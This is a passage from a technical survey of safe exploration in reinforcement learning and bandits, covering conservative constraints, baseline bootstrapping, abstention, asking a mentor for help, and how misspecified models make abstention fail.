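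The constraint matters much less over a long run. With K alternatives and n rounds, the regret of an ordinary method is of order √(nKL), where L grows very slowly with n. Conservative UCB adds a term of order KL/(αμ₀). Halving α doubles this term, but a longer run hardly changes it. A cruder method, which builds up a budget with the default before experimenting, multiplies the main term by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid extra regret of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case. In their simulations with α = 0.1, the average regret eventually came close to that of the unconstrained method.

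The constraint applies to expected rewards, so an unlucky run can still earn less. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the agent actually receives. In both versions, good rounds can offset bad ones, which makes sense for website revenue but not for a catastrophe.

The budget is also harder to track when actions have lasting consequences. In a bandit, playing the default always adds to the budget. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this need not hold in the full reinforcement-learning problem. If an experiment has left the robot on the wrong side of the canal, the robot may spend the next hour under its old policy getting back to the bridge.

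### Copying the old policy where data are thin

Some agents cannot experiment before deployment and must learn from a fixed log of what an older policy did. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a method for this case, called SPIBB. The paper describes it as a knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) algorithm that uses the old policy as its source of help.

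SPIBB counts how often the log contains each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the old policy did. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

Suppose that at some junction the old policy goes straight on 50% of the time, right 30%, left 10% and back 10%. The log contains 50, 30, 8 and 12 examples respectively, and the threshold is 20. The new policy still goes left 10% of the time and back 10%, and it goes either straight on or right the other 80%. It keeps turning left even if all eight recorded left turns went badly, because eight examples are too few to change that probability. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. They have no proof that this variant is safe,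 but it did better in most of their experiments.

Laroche and colleagues' first experiment used a 5 × 5 grid on which a quarter of moves go in the wrong direction. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers repeated the procedure 100,000 times, with a new random log each time, and looked at the average score and the worst 1% of runs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the old policy on average, but fairly often it learned a catastrophic one, sometimes even from a very large log. This happened because the agent greatly overestimated actions that the old policy rarely took but that happened to work on their one or two recorded attempts. Even in the worst 1% of runs, the SPIBB variant scored above the old policy.

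The proven guarantee for the original method is much weaker than these results. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy scores at most ζ less than the old one, where ζ shrinks as the threshold rises. But for this grid, with δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, ζ exceeds 100, even though no policy can score above 1. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds comes from the experiments.

How much this caution hurts performance depends on how good the old policy is. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, SPIBB was too cautious when the old policy was poor and there was little data, and ordinary reinforcement learning did better. When the old policy was very good, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. A developer who doesn't know how good the old policy is therefore doesn't know whether copying it is prudent or too cautious.

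The method needs the old policy as an input, but a log may record only the actions that policy took. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for a version that estimates the policy from the log.

Counting also requires the agent to visit the same state more than once. In a simulated helicopter task, where positions and speeds vary continuously, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a sum of similarities, which gives nearby recorded states more weight than distant ones. With this change, SPIBB improved on the old policy on average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also improved on it in the worst 10% of runs. Standard deep reinforcement learning made the policy worse. But the agent now relies on the assumption that nearby states behave alike.

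### A small bonus for abstaining

The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* decides whether to abstain by comparing policies, rather than by counting data as SPIBB does. It applies to single decisions between two options, such as whether to give a patient a drug, and learns from records of past patients.

The learner has two stages, each with half of the data:

1. It finds the policy with the best estimated results, along with all the policies that do nearly as well. For each of these, it creates a version that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one.
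2. It chooses the version with the best estimated results on the other half of the data.

Abstaining earns the average outcome of the two options plus a small bonus p. Suppose a patient's expected outcome is 0.70 with the drug and 0.50 without it, and p = 0.02. Abstaining is then worth 0.62. If q is the chance that the learner picks the better option, acting is worth 0.50 + 0.20q, so acting pays only when q is above 0.6. In general, if the two outcomes differ by τ, acting pays when

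q > 1/2 + p/τ.

If the outcomes were 0.52 and 0.50, the right-hand side would be 1.5, so abstaining would beat even a learner that was always right. The bonus therefore encourages abstention mainly where the choice makes little difference, which is also where good policies are hardest to distinguish.

With n records, the paper proves that the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

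(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²).

Here d measures how flexible the class of policies is, and κ is the smallest chance any patient had of receiving either option in the records. The class need not contain the best policy overall. Without a bonus, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as much data, the bound with a bonus falls almost 100-fold and the bound without one falls about 10-fold.

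Part of this improvement comes from the scoring. The regret compares the learner with a policy that never abstains, so only the learner can collect the bonus. The bonus measures a real benefit if the doctor who takes over does better than a coin flip by p, but the slower rate applies if the fallback does no better than a coin flip. The proof also assumes that patients' recorded characteristics account for who received the drug. If doctors gave it to patients who looked healthier in a way the records omit, the policies could all give the same wrong answer.

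The paper also uses the method to improve an existing policy safely. The old policy takes over wherever the learner abstains, and a test on separate data must show with 95% confidence that this combination is better before it replaces the old policy. If the combination fails the test, the method tries a larger bonus, up to 0.20. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the rate of false approvals stayed at or below 5%. With at least 1,000 records, the method found improvements more often than its competitors. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method that never abstains did better. Splitting the data and testing several bonuses both make improvements harder to find, especially in a small dataset.

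### Learning which action is cautious

In all the methods so far, a person chooses the fallback. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can find a cautious action for itself. The agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. An eleventh action always earns 0.25. The researchers think of this action as asking for help, but the agent sees only a numbered action. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters, which it has never seen.

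The method trains 2,000 networks to predict rewards. To choose a policy, it repeatedly draws 20 of them at random and adjusts the policy to do better under the most pessimistic one. All the networks have learned that the eleventh action earns 0.25. For a picture of a boot, they disagree about the other ten actions, which are the digits, and a pessimistic network is likely to predict a low reward for any of them. The eleventh action then looks best, although no one has labelled it as safe or the boot as unfamiliar.

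When the method optimised its policy separately for each picture, the agent chose the eleventh action, asking for help, for 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. Most of the letters it tried to name as digits resembled digits, such as "o" and "s", which look like 0 and 5. When the method optimised one policy for all the clothing together, the rate for clothing fell to 29%, because the network that is most pessimistic overall may not be pessimistic about a particular boot. On familiar digits, the agent asked for help less than 2% of the time and remained at least 96.9% accurate.

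In another task, help was only sometimes available, and a signal showed when it was. Asking earned 0.05 if help was available and lost about 1.22 if it wasn't, as much as the worst possible wrong answer. Higher digits earned more for a right answer and lost more for a wrong one. On unfamiliar pictures, the cautious agents often asked for help when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and tended to choose low digits, where a mistake loses less. An agent that always asked when unsure would have lost about 1.22 each time help was unavailable.

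The agents learned this from training data in which help was sometimes unavailable, and their caution depended on having enough data. With only 1% of the digit images and some noise in the rewards, they were not cautious, because the networks had not yet learned that the eleventh action was reliable. With 10%, they were more cautious than with the full set.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also built a simple driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one increased with speed. In the test, obstacles appeared on the road as well. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks predicted that hitting an obstacle on the road would bring as large a penalty as hitting one beside it. If every network had learned to ignore obstacles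 on the road, as the networks in the previous section all ignored motion, the agent would have had no reason to slow down.

The method is still limited to small problems because it needs exact calculations over a table of states. It also covers only uncertainty about rewards and assumes the agent knows where its actions lead.

### When the fallback takes over

On the 5 × 5 grid, Laroche and colleagues also tested an older method that plans for the worst case consistent with its data. Its agents stayed in the middle of the grid, where they had the most data, instead of heading for the goal. They did even worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

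A gate can also reject everything, as when a language model refuses every question. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained networks on two simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart, and extracted rules from their behaviour. Each rule gave one action for one kind of state, and its confidence was the share of visits to that kind of state on which the network had chosen that action. Liu combined the rules into a new policy, which fell back on the original networks where no rule was confident enough.

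With a threshold of 0.90, so few rules qualified that the fallback made 100% of the decisions in testing. With a threshold of 0.70, it made only 1.7% of them on the pole-balancing task. Liu tried only these two settings, so the results do not show where between them the fallback starts to take over. The higher threshold also did not guarantee better rules, because this kind of confidence measures consistency, and a network that makes the same mistake every time produces a rule with a confidence of 1.00.

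A good score can hide this failure. On the pole-balancing task, the original networks acting together scored 500, the maximum, while the combined rules at 0.70 scored 206. A policy that always fell back on these networks would therefore appear to have excellent rules, even though it never used them. Liu recommends reporting both the score and how often the policy uses the fallback.

Caution can also hinder learning during training. Many safe reinforcement-learning agents use a safety critic, a network that predicts the future harm from an action, such as collisions. Developers often bias it to overestimate harm, because underestimates are dangerous. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can make all actions look similarly dangerous, so the agent gets little information about which are safer.

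The method adds caution selectively, through an extra penalty that grows with the critic's uncertainty about an action and doubles if the predicted cost is above average. After each update, the method also finds the most uncertain examples and estimates their costs from similar examples that the critic is more confident about. The table gives average reward and cost on three of the six simulated tasks. In the first two, a robot car has to reach buttons while avoiding hazards, and in the third, a running robot has to stay below a speed limit.

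| Task | No safety critic: reward / cost | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Selective caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations than an agent with no safety critic. Compared with the conservative critic, selective caution raised the reward by 16% on CarButton1 and 19% on CarButton2, with nearly the same safety cost. On the running task, it lowered both the safety cost and the reward.

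Estimating costs from similar examples again assumes that similar situations carry similar costs. Near a kerb, a few centimetres can separate a safe position from a fall, and a critic that estimates missing costs this way may make the agent less cautious where the critic has the least data.

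## Can an agent learn without ever making an irreparable mistake?

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two possible worlds to show why an agent with no prior knowledge or help cannot be sure of avoiding an irreparable mistake. In one world, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in before its first move, so being more intelligent would not help. If it picks a with probability q, its chance of ruin is 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, so the chance is at least 50% in at least one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

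Some guarantees avoid the problem by defining regret relative to the best policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in Hell then has no regret, since every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

### Scoring an agent by its chance of survival

Plaut and colleagues let an agent ask a mentor for help. At step t, the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers describing its situation, and either acts or asks. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. They score the agent by the product of these chances over all steps. Because each chance is conditional on survival so far, the product is the overall chance of survival even if the risks at different steps are related.

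Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. If regret is 0.01, the agent's chance of survival is e^(−0.01) times the mentor's, or about 99% of it. The aim is for total regret to approach zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. An agent that knows it has a longer run ahead can take smaller risks at each step, though regret cannot be expected to fall during a run.

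The agent never observes the payoffs. A robot that crosses a road unharmed doesn't find out whether its chance of doing so was 99.9% or 60%. The agent learns only by asking the mentor and seeing the mentor's action for the current input.

To use that answer elsewhere, the agent needs a structural assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If π^m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

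|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety between the mentor's action for this input and its action for the other one. The right side is a constant L times the distance between the inputs. If L = 0.5 and the inputs are 0.1 apart, using the mentor's action from the other input lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.05. In Plaut and colleagues' example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, a 3.1 mm spot in the same place is probably safe to ignore too. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could hold only under a measure of distance that put the two spots far apart.

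### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, an agent that rarely asks questions can face near-certain catastrophe. Suppose T = 1,000,000 inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, a range split into 10,000 equal sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and a coin flip decides which.

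The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises towards the middle with slope L. With L = 1, it peaks at 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. This satisfies local generalization. Both actions have zero risk at every edge, so the right action can change freely from one section to the next, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess there. It therefore acts wrongly on about 450,000 inputs, and its chance of surviving them all is about e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly survive.

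With fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could ask in every one. With a million, the wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent could guess every time and still survive with a probability of about 88%. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, which is possible whenever the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero.

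This argument works only if the mentor's policy could follow any pattern across the sections. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, limited class. One measure of such a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Rules of the form "turn back if the slope is steeper than c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule turns back on a gentle slope but carries on up a steeper one. In the example with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

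A finite VC dimension is enough for the theorem if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that they are at most a fixed number of times more likely to fall in any region than they would be under a uniform distribution. Without smoothness, an adversary could keep choosing slopes between the steepest known to be safe and the gentlest known to be dangerous. In that case, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner.

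### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The algorithm builds on Hedge, a standard method for learning from a set of candidate policies. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weight.
2. At each step, with a small probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
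3. On other steps, it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks up the action that policy proposes.
4. It finds the nearest recorded input for which the mentor chose the same action. If that input is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The check in step 4 counts only inputs with the same action. If the mentor braked in a very similar situation, that is no evidence that accelerating is safe.

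Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance check limits how dangerous each departure can be. A parameter ε controls both. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about Tε mistakes, and each lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lε^(1/n), because ε^(1/n) is the distance threshold. The total regret is therefore about Tε^(1+1/n). With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), this gives

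regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and questions ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

For n = 1 and T = 1,000,000, ε is 0.0001. The agent asks questions at random on 10% of steps (p = 1/√(εT)), and these make up most of the 100,000 questions it asks. It makes about 100 mistakes. If L = 1, each adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so together they add at most about 0.01.

More dimensions make the result much weaker:

| Dimension n | Distance threshold | Questions in 1,000,000 steps | Regret |
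|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 530,000 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

With ten dimensions, the mentor handles 72% of the steps, and the bound still allows the agent's chance of survival to fall to about 60% of the mentor's. These are worst-case limits with the constants left out, so a real agent might do better or worse than the table shows. But it is hard to stop the limits from getting worse as dimensions are added, because each one multiplies the number of small regions the agent has to ask about. A robot's camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good summary of the image might have only a few.

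Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn that class when mistakes may be catastrophic, provided it can ask a mentor for help. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless. They suggest avoiding high-stakes applications unless a mentor is available who is almost always safe.

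### When actions change what comes next

This kind of regret compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent meets. If the robot wanders into a dead end where every action is poor, regret compares its action with what the mentor would do there. This regret also counts only survival, so parcels don't affect it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to the full reinforcement-learning problem, where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. The mentor and the agent now start from the same state and run separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven on the first step and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

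The algorithm works in much the same way, but local generalization must now also cover consequences, meaning that the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. The proof divides the loss in reward into two parts, one from ending up in worse states than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions in those states.

Roughly speaking, a departure from the mentor's course can reduce the reward by at most 1 at each remaining step, or T in total. If the total regret for avoiding catastrophe is R, the loss in reward is provably at most (T + 1)R. Since R approaches zero as T grows, so does the average loss per step.

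Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million steps and n = 1, the agent asks about 32,000 questions and loses at most 32,000 of a possible 1,000,000 in reward. It asks about a third as many questions as the earlier algorithm, but its catastrophe regret is about 0.03 instead of 0.01. For n = 10, the number of questions and the lost reward both rise to about 530,000.

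According to the paper, the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Building the list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation, and the agent has to measure distances between states perfectly, even though a slippery floor can look just like a safe one. Starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks, but the proof assumes that it starts with none.

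### With no one to ask

A robot out of radio range cannot ask a mentor for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain safely. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions, and at each step it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining earns a reward of 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees its reward with random noise added when it acts, and learns nothing when it abstains.

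The agent knows one point, the origin, where acting earns a positive reward on average. An input's distance from the origin measures how far out-of-distribution it is, meaning how much it differs from the inputs the agent has learned from. The structural assumption is that the expected reward for acting is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Acting at distance d therefore loses at most Ld on average, and the agent knows this limit before it tries anything.

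Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. Suppose the reward is 1 − L‖x‖, and very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. An agent that always acts on its first step, whatever the input, then has infinite expected regret from that step alone. Standard bandit algorithms do this because they start by trying every option at least once. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps before acting doesn't help.

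A second theorem shows that caution is not always enough. Suppose every input is at distance T, with L = 1 and T = 1,000, and acting always earns 1 in one world and −999 in another. An agent that never acts gives up 1,000 in the good world, while an agent that acts even once loses 999 in the bad one. Averaged over the two worlds, either agent loses about 500 or more, and this loss grows in proportion to T. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, because the agent has no nearby inputs on which it could try acting without risking a large loss.

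### A trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only where a mistake would be tolerable. It abstains on every input outside a trusted region, a ball around the origin with radius ln T. It divides the region into small cubes, called bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). For T = 500,000 and n = 1, the region extends 13.1 on either side of the origin and contains about 2,080 bins, each 0.0126 wide.

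Inside the region, the agent acts until it has evidence that a bin is bad. It certifies a bin as bad, and abstains there from then on, when

average reward + γ(k) + L√n·w < 0.

Here γ(k) is the margin of error after k attempts in the bin, and L√n·w allows for differences in reward within the bin. The agent therefore gives up on a bin only when even an optimistic estimate of its reward is negative.

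With L = 1, a noise variance of 1 and a standard value for a constant in γ(k), the margin is about √(106/k). The agent rejects a bin with an average reward of −12 after one attempt, but it needs five attempts at −5 and 110 at −1, so it is slowest to reject the bins where each mistake does the least harm.

This agent makes mistakes, but each one loses at most about L ln T on average, which is 13 in the example. If the true slope is steeper than L, that limit no longer holds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. The agent avoids losses too large to recover from within a run of length T, which is a weaker guarantee than never entering a trap.

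The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T·ν̄(ln T),

where σ² measures the noise and ν̄(ln T) is the chance that an input lies at least ln T from the origin. The first term is the price of learning inside the region, and the second is the price of abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the total grows more slowly than T. But with n = 1, L = σ² = 1 and T = 500,000, the first term is already about 2.2 million before constants. An agent that never acted would lose at most 500,000, so at this length of run the bound says nothing useful, and the evidence comes from simulations.

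### Four simulated worlds

Liaw and Plaut simulated one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. They drew the inputs from either a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 5, where extreme values are very rare, or a Cauchy distribution, where extreme values are common enough that the average distance from the origin is infinite. The reward for acting was either 1 everywhere or 1 − |x|, which is positive only within 1 of the origin. They compared their algorithm with always acting, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard bandit method that explores without regard to distance.

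When acting always earned 1, caution had no benefit, and both the cautious algorithm and Lipschitz UCB1 did well. When the reward was 1 − |x|, always acting did terribly, and always abstaining missed the rewards available near the origin. Lipschitz UCB1 still did well with Gaussian inputs, because inputs far enough from the origin to be disastrous almost never occurred, but it did very badly with Cauchy inputs. The cautious algorithm learned where to act with both kinds of input.

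About 4.8% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the trusted region at T = 500,000, compared with about four in a billion Gaussian inputs. If acting is in fact safe everywhere, the agent needlessly abstains about 24,000 times with Cauchy inputs. Because the region's radius grows only as ln T, halving the 4.8% share would require squaring the length of the run.

These simulations illustrate the theory but don't test it very hard. The reward changed smoothly, as the algorithm assumes, and Liaw and Plaut found no other risk-sensitive method they could fairly compare with theirs. The algorithm also uses its data inefficiently, because a bad result in one bin has no effect on neighbouring bins and good results near the edge never enlarge the trusted region.

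### Assuming the worst of every plausible world

Older work assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the whole world instead of using distances between inputs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a finite or infinite list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates that probability by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

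To choose an action, the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. Suppose a robot has three models, with probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A shortcut earns a reward of 0.8 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while the usual route earns 0.6 under both. With β = 0.85, the robot considers only the first model and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two and takes the usual route, because its worst case is 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the shortcut.

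A purely pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter's agent sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy, in proportion to their current probabilities, and uses them to calculate the value of following the mentor. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the chance of deferring approaches zero.

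Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that a program in a certain class can detect, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world μ. The proof uses a second world, μ_E, that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of μ. Until E happens, both worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at c_E. If β is high enough to keep μ_E among the worlds the agent considers, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

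The theorem applies even to disasters that the designers never thought to describe, but it may require extreme pessimism. If w(μ) and c_E are both 0.01, keeping the risk below 5% requires β = 0.999995. A long initial period of mentor-led actions would help by raising the probability the agent assigns to the true world. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and harmless novelty, so a robot that has never crossed a certain bridge may wait for the mentor to take it across first, even if the bridge is sound.

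A pessimistic agent can do more than imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

But the theorem doesn't limit how many questions the agent asks before it becomes self-sufficient, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models. The set has to include the true world, and the only easy way to ensure that is to make the set enormous. Cohen and Hutter suggest a set that covers essentially any computable world, but no practical computer could keep the probabilities of all its models up to date.

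### A short list of possible worlds

Kosoy makes the calculation manageable by assuming finite numbers of states and actions, and a finite number N of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor. Kosoy also assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and, in every state, has more than some minimum chance of taking an optimal action.

The agent periodically samples a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and follows the best policy for it. It discards hypotheses whose probability has become very small. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which cannot lead into a trap because the mentor never enters one. Otherwise it asks the mentor to act.

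Kosoy's agent values later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. If the discount is small enough that the agent effectively plans a million steps ahead, its regret is of order 1,000,000^(3/4), or about 32,000, and it defers about 1,000,000^(1/4), or 32, times. These figures omit factors that depend on the problem. The bounds also grow as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so 1,000 hypotheses would multiply them by about 32,000. But the number of deferrals grows far more slowly with the length of the run than it does for an agent that relies on distances. One answer can rule out whole hypotheses, whereas local generalization lets the agent apply an answer only to nearby situations.

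Kosoy's agent also approaches the best possible reward, even if the mentor is usually mediocre, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will match the mentor. Kosoy's stronger guarantee requires the true world to be on a finite list of possibilities. Plaut and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many applications, since a robot in a real town never meets exactly the same state twice.

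### What the theorems assume

All five results assume that the fallback is available at every step. The mentor answers before anything else happens, and abstaining in Liaw and Plaut's model never loses anything, even for a robot on a level crossing. The other premises differ:

| Result | What must be true | What the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, on avoiding catastrophe | The mentor has a fixed policy and always some minimum chance of avoiding catastrophe. Local generalization holds. The policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. | A finite set of actions, a policy class that includes the mentor's policy, exact distances between inputs, and the length of the run |
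| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* | The mentor has a fixed policy. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and local generalization holds for it. The policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smooth states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. | A finite set of actions, a full view of the state, a policy class that includes the mentor's policy, exact distances between states, and the length of the run |
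| Liaw and Plaut | Abstaining always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 on average, earns a positive reward at the origin, and changes in value by at most L per unit of distance. Inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The noise is independent and rarely extreme. | The origin, distances from it, L, the noise level σ², and the length of the run |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and the mentor's policy both have positive prior probability. The set of world-models includes the doomed version of the true world for each event of concern. Observed rewards stay above some positive minimum. The mentor does not cause the event. | Finite sets of actions, observations and rewards, and enough computing power to update every model |
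| Kosoy | The true world and mentor are among the N hypotheses. Under every hypothesis, the mentor avoids all traps and has some minimum chance of acting optimally. | Finite sets of states and actions, the reward function, the list of hypotheses, and a known discount close enough to none |

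## Why does abstention fail when the agent's assumptions are wrong?

Abstaining when uncertain protects an agent only if its uncertainty estimate is high where it is likely to be wrong. A confidence interval measures the scatter in the data and is calculated on the assumption that the model has the right form. More data average out the scatter, so if the form is wrong, the interval still narrows, but around a wrong value. The agent then stops abstaining, just as it would if the value were right.

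### When two states share one estimate

Suppose a delivery robot has to push doors open. Wooden doors jam 30% of the time and metal doors 40%. The robot meets both kinds equally often but assumes all doors are alike. It pushes a door only if its whole interval for the jam rate lies below 0.37. Otherwise it calls its operator, who pushes the door by remote control, so the robot still learns whether the door jams. The right policy is to push the wooden doors and call about the metal ones.

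The pooled failure rate is 0.35. If the robot's estimate is exactly that, the Hoeffding inequality with δ = 0.05 gives these intervals:

| Doors observed | Interval | Decision | Chance that such an interval contains 0.40, the rate for metal doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 0.25 to 0.45 | Call | 92% |
| 1,850 | 0.32 to 0.38 | Call | 5% |
| 18,500 | 0.34 to 0.36 | Push | Almost 0 |

The robot starts pushing every door after about 4,600 observations. Its interval is correct for the average across all doors, but not for wooden or metal doors taken separately. If it kept separate records for the two types, it would start pushing wooden doors after seeing about 380 of them and would keep calling about the metal ones.

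In this case the mistake loses little reward. Under the three-valued reward, a failure threshold of 0.37 corresponds to λ ≈ 1.7, so pushing a metal door has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.40 × 1.7 = −0.08. Let ε now be the size of the misspecification, meaning the largest difference between any door's failure rate and the average. Acting loses at most (1 + λ)ε in expected reward compared with abstaining, which is 0.135 for these doors.

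But the robot has no guarantee that ε is small. Suppose 2% of the doors are glass and always break, while the rest fail 30% of the time. The average failure rate is 0.314, so after about 590 observations the robot pushes every door, including the glass ones. If glass doors were rarer, they would affect the average even less.

### Certain and never corrected

KWIK learners have the same weakness. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even when the true function is not in the hypothesis class, and accept that the predictions may then be inaccurate. A learner that meets this definition must therefore eventually stop abstaining, even in that case.

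In the bar puzzle, the learner assumes there is one instigator and one peacemaker. Suppose that in fact A and B both start fights and C keeps the peace. On the first night A comes alone, the learner abstains, and there is a fight. Two hypotheses survive, both with A as the instigator and either B or C as the peacemaker. The next night B comes alone. Neither hypothesis allows a fight without A, so the learner predicts a quiet night with complete certainty, but B starts a fight.

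The learner never finds out, because it receives a label only after abstaining. When A and B come together, it abstains once more, sees a fight, and concludes that A is the instigator and C is the peacemaker. It is then right about all of the eight possible guest lists except B alone, so if B comes alone every Tuesday, it is wrong every time.

The enumeration algorithm checks whether any hypothesis survives. If none does, the truth must lie outside the class. This never happens when there are only two possible answers, because the learner abstains only when the surviving hypotheses are split between "fight" and "no fight", so some of them will agree with whichever label arrives. Numerical labels can rule out every hypothesis. In the beacon problem, for example, two distances may define circles that do not meet, which proves that no single beacon produced them.

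Labels after every round would also expose the mistake, since B's first fight contradicts both surviving hypotheses. Sayedi and colleagues' learner gets such labels, but *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) points out that the analysis of learners with a budget of mistakes still assumes that the truth is in the class. The 2017 paper drops that assumption and bounds regret instead. But in this bar, even the best hypothesis in the class is wrong about either A or B, so a learner that matches it is still wrong on some nights.

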